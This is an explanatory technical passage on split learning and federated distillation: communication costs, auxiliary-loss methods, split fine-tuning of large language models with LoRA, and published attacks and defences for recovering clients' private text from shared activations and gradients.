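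FedGKT can send much more data than FedAvg, because a client has to upload features for every image. The features of one small photograph take up 64 KB, while a whole ResNet-110 takes up 4.6 MB. With 3,125 images, the average per client in the CIFAR experiments by He and colleagues, a client uploads about 200 MB per round, compared with 9.2 MB in both directions under FedAvg. FedGKT would send less than FedAvg here only for clients with fewer than about 140 images. Even so, He and colleagues conclude that sending features needs less bandwidth than sending the model, and Mora and colleagues write that FedGKT usually sends less data than FedAvg. FedGKT does send less than split learning, because the server returns a few logits per image instead of a gradient as large as the features.

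### What the server receives

FedGKT shows the server more about each private record than either of the methods it combines.

| Method | Sent for each private record | Sent for each public input |
|---|---|---|
| FedMD | Nothing | Predictions |
| Split learning, basic form | Features and label | Nothing |
| Split learning, U-shaped | Features, and a gradient that depends on the label | Nothing |
| FedGKT | Features, label and the client's predictions | Nothing |

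The labels alone reveal every client's exact class mix, and Mora and colleagues warn that disclosing labels may violate privacy. Chaoyang He and colleagues argue that sharing features is safer than sharing parameters or gradients, because an attacker sees only the features of a network that is still training. They did not test this, and they list the missing analysis as their first limitation.

Later attacks on smashed data give reasons to doubt that FedGKT's features protect the client's images. SDAR reconstructed images well when the client held four blocks of layers, and a FedGKT client passes its images through only one layer before sending the resulting features. Each photograph has 3,072 numbers and its features have 16,384, so the layer need not discard any information. FedGKT does make it harder for a malicious server to hijack training, because the server returns only logits, not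 a gradient for the client's features.

### An auxiliary loss on the client

A loss from the client's own classifier can also replace the server's gradient without any distillation. In *Accelerating Federated Learning with Split Learning on Locally Generated Losses*, Han, Bhatti and colleagues (2021) proposed training the two halves of the model in parallel this way. The client attaches a small auxiliary network to its last layer, computes a loss from that network's prediction and backpropagates it through its own layers. It still sends the smashed data and labels to the server, which trains its own layers on them but sends nothing back.

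In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, Alice's output was 2, Bob's weight was 1.5 and the right answer was 2. Bob returned a gradient of 1.5, so Alice lowered her output. If Alice instead uses an auxiliary weight of 0.5, her local prediction is 1, which is too low, so her gradient is −0.5 and she raises her output. After one step, the loss of the joint network is 0.43, compared with 0.07 when Bob returned his gradient. Bob can adapt to Alice's output over further steps, but he and Alice are now reducing different errors.

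Zihad, Owino and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real networks in *Decoupled Split Learning via Auxiliary Loss*. They divided a ResNet-110 so that the client held 12, 17 or 26 of its 54 blocks, and used a single fully connected layer as the auxiliary network. With one, five and ten clients, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the decoupled method's accuracy over 50 passes stayed close to that of ordinary split learning.

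Traffic fell by half because the server sent no gradient back. Zihad and colleagues report that ordinary split learning with an early cut transfers about 6.5 GB over all of training. Judging by the size of a standard ResNet-110's outputs, that figure covers only one pass over the 50,000 images, so the full saving would be much larger. Each pass took somewhat longer, because the auxiliary network added computation and their set-up spent little time on communication. Clinics with slow connections might find each pass faster.

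They also report up to 58% lower peak memory, but this probably overstates what a client would save. Memory use for ordinary split learning hardly changed with where the network was cut, although a client with 12 blocks should need much less than one with 26. The baseline therefore seems to include the server's part of the network. In either method, a client must store the outputs of its own layers for its backward pass.

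### Two objectives instead of one

When the server returns its gradient, the client's and server's layers both reduce the same loss. *Federated Split Learning with Improved Communication and Storage Efficiency* (Mu and Shen, 2025) gives the two objectives that replace this shared loss. The client's layers and the auxiliary network minimise the auxiliary loss, and the server's layers minimise the real loss on whatever features the clients produce.

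Features that suit a small classifier may be useless to a larger network. Suppose a patient is ill if exactly one of two tests is positive, and all four combinations of results are equally common. The client can send only one number, a weighted sum of the results. If it sends their plain sum, a server with a hidden layer can diagnose every patient, because the sum is 1 for the ill and 0 or 2 for the healthy. But a linear auxiliary classifier has its lowest loss when it ignores the sum and gives everyone a 50% chance of illness, so its loss does not train the client's layer to send anything informative. A larger auxiliary network would solve this but use more of the client's computing resources. Zihad and colleagues also warn that a very powerful one could do the work meant for the client's layers, leaving them with features that do not suit the server.

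The server also has to learn from features that keep changing. Mu and Shen prove that the client's half approaches a stationary point, where its gradient is zero, at the usual rate of 1/√T over T rounds. Their bound for the server has an extra term,

4G² / ((2n − 1)T) · Σₜ Σᵢ dᵢₜ,

where n is the number of clients, G² limits the squared length of the server's gradients and dᵢₜ is the distance between client i's features in round t and the features its best layers would produce. With ten clients, G² = 1 and an average distance of 0.1, the term is 0.21 however long training lasts. It vanishes only if the clients' features settle down.

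In CSE-FSL, clients send smashed data only once every h batches, which cuts feature traffic by a further factor of h. The server keeps a single set of back layers.

### Estimating the server's gradient: FSL-SAGE

Nair, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to restore the lost feedback in *FSL-SAGE*. Clients again use an auxiliary network to update without waiting, but the server periodically retrains that network to imitate its own gradients. For client i, it chooses the auxiliary parameters a that minimise

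½ Σⱼ ‖ĝ(a; zⱼ, yⱼ) − gⱼ‖²,

where zⱼ and yⱼ are smashed data and labels that the client sent earlier, gⱼ is the gradient that the server's layers produce for them, and ĝ is the auxiliary network's estimate. In the example above, Alice's auxiliary weight gave −0.5 where Bob's gradient was 1.5, an error of ½ · 2² = 2. Retraining would move her weight towards 1.5, where the two gradients agree.

In the experiments, ten clients trained a ResNet-18. They sent smashed data every five steps, and the server retrained their auxiliary networks every ten rounds. The table shows each method's best accuracy, in percent, within 200 GiB of traffic.

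| Method | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-100, even | CIFAR-10, skewed | CIFAR-100, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.08 | 45.79 | 42.72 | 35.26 |
| SplitFed version 1 | 84.21 | 50.78 | 81.48 | 51.03 |
| SplitFed version 2 | 81.42 | 45.54 | 46.79 | 35.57 |
| CSE-FSL | 83.74 | 50.94 | 80.40 | 49.55 |
| FSL-SAGE | 85.71 | 56.06 | 82.75 | 51.90 |

The comparison with CSE-FSL is the most direct measure of what the server's feedback adds, about two points in three columns and five in the other. To reach 81% on evenly spread CIFAR-10 data, CSE-FSL needed 2.2 times as much traffic as FSL-SAGE, and SplitFed version 2 needed ten times as much. The FedAvg row is less reliable. FedAvg and SplitFed version 1 should learn the same model after the same number of rounds, but they differ by 39 points on skewed CIFAR-10. The traffic limit did, however, allow FedAvg many more rounds.

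The method does not always save traffic either. When Nair and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 medium on three clients, FedAvg made the most progress per byte, because sending the model once per round took less traffic than sending features.

Their convergence bound includes a term that shrinks as 1/√T and the average squared difference between the estimated and true gradients. If the auxiliary network is too simple to imitate the server's layers, that error remains, but a network complex enough to imitate them may burden the client. The retraining also gives the server back some control over the client's updates, so a malicious server could try to train the auxiliary network to produce hijacking gradients.

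### Cheaper updates on the client

The auxiliary network in the FSL-SAGE image tests had 2.1 million parameters, three times as many as the client's own layers. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this extra load in *Lean Clients, Full Accuracy* by removing the client's backward pass. Their method, HERON-SFL, estimates the gradient by running the client's layers and auxiliary network forwards twice, the second time with slightly altered parameters:

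g = (d/μ) · [ℓ(θ + μu) − ℓ(θ)] · u.

Here ℓ is the client's loss, θ its d parameters, u a random direction of length one and μ a small step. For a single parameter with loss w² at w = 3, a step of 0.01 raises the loss from 9 to 9.0601, which gives an estimate of 6.01 for a true gradient of 6. With many parameters, each estimate is noisy because it measures the slope in only one random direction. Kou and colleagues therefore use these estimates only for the client's small part of the model, while the server trains in the usual way.

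HERON-SFL cut the client's peak memory by up to 64% and its computation per step by up to 33%, with accuracy similar to other methods that use auxiliary networks. Its convergence proof assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution, so it does not cover hospitals whose patient populations differ.

### A small model the client can keep

After split learning, a hospital still needs the server to classify each new scan. *BESplit* (Xie, Lyu and Huang, 2026) uses distillation to remove that dependence. Alongside ordinary split training, each client trains a small complete model on its own labels and with two teachers, the global model and the client's own front layers. The small model learns to match the global model's predictions and to reproduce the distances the front layers put between images, so two scans that those layers place close together should also be close in the small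 model.

BESplit also adapts split training to skewed data. The server gives less weight to clients whose predictions are uncertain, and it pairs clients with complementary class mixes so that each can learn from the other's smashed data. The table shows accuracy in percent at a Dirichlet parameter of 1, and its third column gives the best result among ten competing methods.

| Dataset | SplitFed | Best competitor | BESplit, global model | BESplit, small local model |
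|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC (skin images) | 60.07 | 64.52 | 67.45 | 66.97 |
| HAM10000 | 63.76 | 67.90 | 70.46 | 68.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.80 | 73.48 | 74.89 | 74.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.21 | 56.89 | 59.82 | 57.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.64 | 66.60 | 68.17 | 66.15 |

The small model stayed within about two points of the global one and beat SplitFed's full network on every dataset. All the methods did worse on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, which is normally much harder, so the CIFAR-10 models were probably undertrained. The main test of BESplit's parts removed the pairing and the weighting but kept both teachers, so it does not show how much distillation contributed.

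BESplit does not shorten the wait for the server, because clients still need gradients from the server to train their front layers. The server also receives smashed data and labels throughout training, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the server could use these to reconstruct inputs. The small model protects only the scans that a hospital classifies itself after training.

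## Large language models: split fine-tuning and the size of shared predictions

A law firm that wants a language model to draft contracts in its own style would normally fine-tune one, which means taking a model already trained on public text and training it further on the firm's own documents. *HSplitLoRA* (2025) reports that fine-tuning LLaMA 3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, needs over 20 GB of graphics memory, more than most client devices have. The firm could rent a cloud provider's machines, but then it would have to send the provider its documents. The provider could instead send the firm the model, but vendors generally treat the weights as valuable property, as Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*. Split learning offers a way round both problems, and it works with a single client.

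A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a stack of similar layers called transformer blocks processes the vectors, and an output layer scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. In fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token of a document from the tokens before it.

### LoRA and SplitLoRA

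Most of these systems use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pre-trained weights and trains only a small correction. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

W + BA,

where A reduces the layer's input to r numbers and B expands them to the size of the output. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. With r = 8, A and B have 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. A model with 32 blocks and two such matrices in each would have 4.2 million trainable numbers, which take up 8.4 MB in 16-bit precision. Sending all the parameters of LLaMA 3-8B in that precision would take about 16 GB per round, as Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *FLoKD*.

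LoRA therefore keeps FedAvg's traffic low, because clients exchange only A and B, known as adapters. But each client still has to hold and run the whole frozen model. *SplitLoRA* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by combining LoRA with SplitFed. Each client runs the first blocks and the central server runs the rest, and both train only their adapters. The central server joins all the clients' outputs into one batch, and a separate server averages the clients' adapters every few rounds.

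Lin, Hu and colleagues tested this on two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and three simulated clients that each held the first three blocks of the model. The task was to write restaurant descriptions. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human-written references on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Rank r | Pooled data | SplitLoRA | Federated LoRA |
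|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 67.95 | 67.18 | 65.66 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 69.37 | 68.76 | 68.39 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1 | 69.86 | 70.26 | 67.02 |
| GPT-2 medium | 8 | 70.57 | 69.18 | 69.55 |

SplitLoRA clearly beat federated LoRA with the smallest adapters, but at rank 8 the two were within a point of each other. Federated LoRA took 1.7 times as long to converge on GPT-2 small and 2.1 times as long on GPT-2 medium. This speed advantage depends on the simulated hardware, which had a server eight times as fast as each client and a connection of 600 megabits per second. GPT-2 medium is also less than a twentieth of the size of LLaMA 3-8B.

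### The labels are the text

SplitLoRA's clients send their labels to the server. In a language model, the label at each position is the next token, so the labels are the document shifted by one token. For the phrase "the tenant shall pay", the labels for the first three words are "tenant", "shall" and "pay". A firm that sends its labels therefore reveals its documents to the server, even if the smashed data is protected.

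Lin, Hu and colleagues suggest the U-shaped form as a next step, and private text needs at least this form. In Chen and colleagues' example, which uses the 32-block LLaMA2-7B, the client keeps the embedding layer, the first two blocks, the last two blocks and the output layer, and the server runs the middle 28 blocks.

The U-shaped form needs twice as much traffic as the two-part form. For a sequence of 512 tokens, with a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, the activations take up 4.2 MB in 16-bit precision, and so do the gradients. In the two-part form, the client sends the activations and receives the gradients. In the U-shaped form, it sends 8.4 MB and receives 8.4 MB, which is as much as the LoRA adapters in the earlier example for a whole round. The text itself takes up about 2 kB if each token is a four-byte number.

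A U-shaped client uploads about 252 GB over three passes through 10,000 such sequences. At 20 megabits per second, the upload takes 28 hours. Split fine-tuning therefore reduces the memory a firm needs, but not the bandwidth.

Moving the cut to a later layer reduces traffic in many image networks but not in large language models. Transformer blocks all produce vectors of the same width, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*.

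The firm also depends on the connection after training, because each token the model generates needs a round trip to the server. At 50 milliseconds per round trip, the network adds 25 seconds to a 500-token answer.

### Designs for split fine-tuning

Several designs in the survey by Liu and colleagues take advantage of LoRA's frozen weights. SplitFed version 1 keeps a copy of the server's layers for each client, which would take too much memory for a model of this size. With LoRA, those copies differ only in their adapters, so Menos keeps one frozen copy in graphics memory and swaps each client's adapters in and out. HSplitLoRA gives each client a cut and an adapter rank that suit its hardware. StreamSL freezes the client's layers entirely, so the client has no backward pass to compute and can send the next batch without waiting for a gradient. SFPrompt reduces traffic by having clients leave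 out training examples that would teach the model little.

Many other systems in the survey were built for image classifiers. Of the 17 methods Liu and colleagues list for tuning settings such as where the model is split, the batch size or network use, only four were designed for language models or tested on them. All four use the two-part form, in which the server receives the labels, so the savings reported for these four don't apply directly to a firm that wants to keep its text private.

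### When predictions are larger than the model

Federated distillation looks like a natural alternative, since FedMD's clients send only 200 kB per round for ten classes. But a language model's "classes" are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and it makes a prediction at every position in the text. With a public dataset of 1,000 sequences of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, each client would send

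1,000 × 500 × 100,000 = 50 billion scores.

In 16-bit precision, the shared scores take up 100 GB, about seven times as much as a model with seven billion parameters (14 GB). *Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) accordingly finds distillation most efficient for classification, where each input needs only a few scores, and less efficient for generating text.

One way to shrink the predictions is to send scores for fewer positions and store each score in fewer bits. In *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, Dubey and Huo (2026) have each site predict only the next token after each of 2,048 shared texts. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 32-bit precision, each site's scores still take up 393 MiB, not much less than the small GPT-2's parameters at 473 MiB.

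Simply rounding the scores to 8 bits on a fixed scale damaged the model, because more than half of them fell outside the scale. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 40.5 to 145 in the first round. A perplexity of 40 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Dubey and Huo made two changes:

- The site first shifts each set of scores so that its highest and lowest values are equally far from zero. Scores of −3, 1 and 5 become −4, 0 and 4. The predicted probabilities stay the same.
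- The site adds a small random offset to each score before rounding, and the server, which knows the offsets, subtracts them. The rounding errors then average zero and partly cancel when the server combines the sites' scores.

If all the shifted scores lie between −L and L, the expected loss from compression is at most

L² / (6K(2ᵇ − 1)²)

for K sites and b bits per score. With four sites and 8 bits, Dubey and Huo put it at 0.0026 per text, and in their experiments 8 bits caused no detectable loss. With 4 bits, the bound rises to about 0.75, but the finished model was still no worse than with full precision. The method also trained one model from sites that used GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, whose parameters cannot be averaged. When all the sites used the same architecture, parameter averaging was more accurate.

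Sending only the highest scores at each position saves more data. Ten scores with their token numbers take 60 bytes per position, so the 100 GB in the example above becomes 30 MB. *Communication-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning over Wireless Networks* (2025) adjusts the number of scores to the quality of the connection. Zhang and colleagues warn that sending fewer scores gives the student less to learn from and lowers accuracy.

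FLoKD instead sends the r numbers that A produces inside a block. With r = 8, 1,000 public texts and all 32 blocks, that is 256,000 numbers, and clients send fewer by choosing only the most informative blocks and texts. The server then trains its own adapters to produce vectors that point in the same direction as the average of the clients' vectors. Zhang and colleagues report 50–65% less traffic, with perplexity competitive with other methods. But all parties need the same frozen model, so the method loses distillation's main advantage over parameter averaging. Averaging the clients' vectors also makes sense only if their A matrices stay similar, because different A and B can produce the same correction BA.

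Clients could also exchange text that their fine-tuned models generate. The 1,000 sequences would take up only 2 MB, but they might repeat passages from the private documents. Clients could instead share only a small proxy of the private model, as in FedeKD. A proxy the size of the small GPT-2 would take up about 250 MB, or far less if clients exchanged only its adapters. Nguyen and colleagues tested FedeKD on photographs and retinal scans, so their results do not show how well this would work for text.

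### Recovering text from activations and gradients

Chen and colleagues show that a server can recover most of a client's text even in the U-shaped form. Their attack, BiSR, relies on two features of language models. The client's layers start from weights that the provider already has, and fine-tuning changes them little. And since the labels are the input text shifted by one place, the gradients reveal the same text as the activations. The server follows the protocol and works in three stages:

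1. It runs other text through the pre-trained version of the client's first blocks and trains a decoder to turn the outputs back into tokens. Applied to the client's smashed data, the decoder gives a first draft of the private text.
2. It uses the draft as a guess at the labels and computes the gradient that the pre-trained version of the client's last layers would send. It adjusts the guess until this gradient matches the real one.
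3. It adjusts a set of token vectors until the pre-trained first blocks turn them into the smashed data it received, then picks the token closest to each vector.

The table shows results for LLaMA2-7B, where the client held the first six blocks and the last five. The scores are ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order. A score of 100 means the texts are identical. The gradient column gives results for TAG, an earlier attack. The decoder was trained on news articles with the names and dates replaced.

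| Private text | Gradients only (TAG) | Decoder only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 80.2 | 95.7 | 99.6 |
| Wikipedia articles | 74.4 | 95.9 | 98.5 |
| Maths problems | 82.4 | 85.4 | 96.0 |
| Questions about everyday objects | 77.1 | 82.8 | 95.8 |
| Computer code | 84.9 | 65.1 | 92.6 |

The decoder did worst on code, which least resembles news, but the later stages made up most of the difference. The decoder could also recover names it had never seen in training. When Chen and colleagues trained it on articles with the names blanked out instead of replaced, its score on the news articles fell to 74.2.

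Keeping more blocks on the client gives only limited protection. With LLaMA2 and the six-billion-parameter ChatGLM3, the decoder alone scored above 90 when the client held only a few blocks, and its scores generally fell as the client kept more. But at a depth of six blocks, it still scored 95 on the everyday questions when it had trained on similar ones. A decoder trained for one depth also worked at others, best at those close by. Each additional block also uses memory on the client, which the firm was trying to save.

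Changing the client's layers before training didn't weaken the attack either. When Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned them on code for up to 24,000 steps, the full attack scored 95.1, compared with 93.2 without the fine-tuning. Larger batches weakened the attack's gradient stage but not its decoder.

*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests four attacks on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The server in these tests has the client's current weights at every step. This makes it a somewhat stronger attacker than a real server, which would see the weights only when clients upload updates. The BiSR attack recovered between 95% and 100% of the words in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

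They also tested an attack that needs no training. The server runs its own copy of the client's last layers to get the model's predicted next tokens. This recovered 65% to 71% of the words in counselling conversations about mental health, but only about 12% in short banking requests, which give the model little context for its predictions. The attack recovered more of the counselling text as fine-tuning progressed, because the model became better at predicting it.

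### What the defences cost

This overlap between the attack and the task makes noise a poor defence. If the client distorts its activations enough to stop the server from predicting the next token, the client's own last layers can't predict it either. Chen and colleagues tested three defences at increasing strengths. For each, the table gives the best score among the versions of BiSR they tested and the model's perplexity after fine-tuning.

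| Defence | Model | Weakest setting: text recovered | Perplexity | Strongest setting: text recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on token vectors | LLaMA2-7B | 91.1 | 31.8 | 72.3 | 138.9 |
| Noise on smashed data | LLaMA2-7B | 76.3 | 31.8 | 56.4 | 269.1 |
| NoPeek | GPT-2 large | 81.4 | 5.3 | 33.5 | 93.1 |

Chen and colleagues consider a model useless above a perplexity of 100. With either kind of noise, the model reached that point while the server could still recover more than half the text. NoPeek hid more of the text, but the model's perplexity rose nearly eighteenfold.

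Jin and colleagues propose PrivPair, which distorts the smashed data in a way only the client can undo. The client has two small networks. The first alters the activations before they leave, and the second corrects what the server sends back. Suppose the server's layers doubled a number. The client could add 5 to a private value of 3, send 8, receive 16 and subtract 10 to get 6, which is double 3. Real layers are more complex, so the client trains both networks on public text beforehand. The first learns to make the server's predictions wrong in a way the second can repair. The server's layers stay frozen, because training them on distorted activations would spoil them for normal use.

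The table compares the defences on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy is measured on sorting banking requests into 77 types, and the last two columns show how well BiSR recovered words, in percent. Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 54.3%.

| Defence | Accuracy | Recovered, banking requests | Recovered, counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 96.7 | 99.0 |
| Noise on token vectors | 62.4 | 95.8 | 99.0 |
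| Noise on smashed data | 52.5 | 96.8 | 98.9 |
| NoPeek | 0.0 | 97.4 | 61.7 |
| PrivPair | 66.4 | 8.0 | 26.6 |

Across the four models and two classification tasks, PrivPair's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 0.9. On a small Jetson computer, the client's part of a three-billion-parameter model takes up 2,655 MB, and PrivPair's two networks added 144 MB. Total training time rose by about 40%, mostly because of the preparation on public text.

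The recovery figures are probably too favourable to the defence, because BiSR's decoder was trained on undistorted activations and Jin and colleagues did not retrain it. They argue that a server couldn't do so because it never has the distorted activations for a text it knows. But the client prepares its two networks by running public text through the whole model, with and without the distortion, and the middle blocks are on the server. Unless the client does this preparation elsewhere, the server receives both versions of the same activations, the pairs it would need to learn to remove the distortion.

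Encryption would avoid this problem, but Liu and colleagues consider homomorphic encryption too slow for split fine-tuning at present.

### One client or many

Chen and colleagues and Jin and colleagues each attacked a single client. In SplitFed-style training with several clients, the server can attack each one in the same way, because it receives their smashed data separately. Having several clients may even add a risk, because Jin and colleagues let trusted clients share one pair of PrivPair networks, and one dishonest member could give the server the means to read the whole group's text.

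Accuracy with one client is weak evidence of accuracy in a federation. Jin and colleagues also trained with 64 clients, eight per round, and accuracy on the classification tasks stayed within two points of the one-client result. But they describe only dividing the data into separate parts, not skewing it across clients. HSplitLoRA deals with differences in clients' hardware, not in their data.

Liu and colleagues list 25 methods for the accuracy problems that arise with many clients, 17 of them for heterogeneous data. Only two had been tested on language-model data, and some of the others would be hard to apply to language models. MergeSFL joins the clients' smashed data into one batch, which could exhaust the server's memory because these activations are so large. Blending pairs of training examples helps some image classifiers but doesn't work for generated text, because averaging two sentences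 doesn't produce a sentence.
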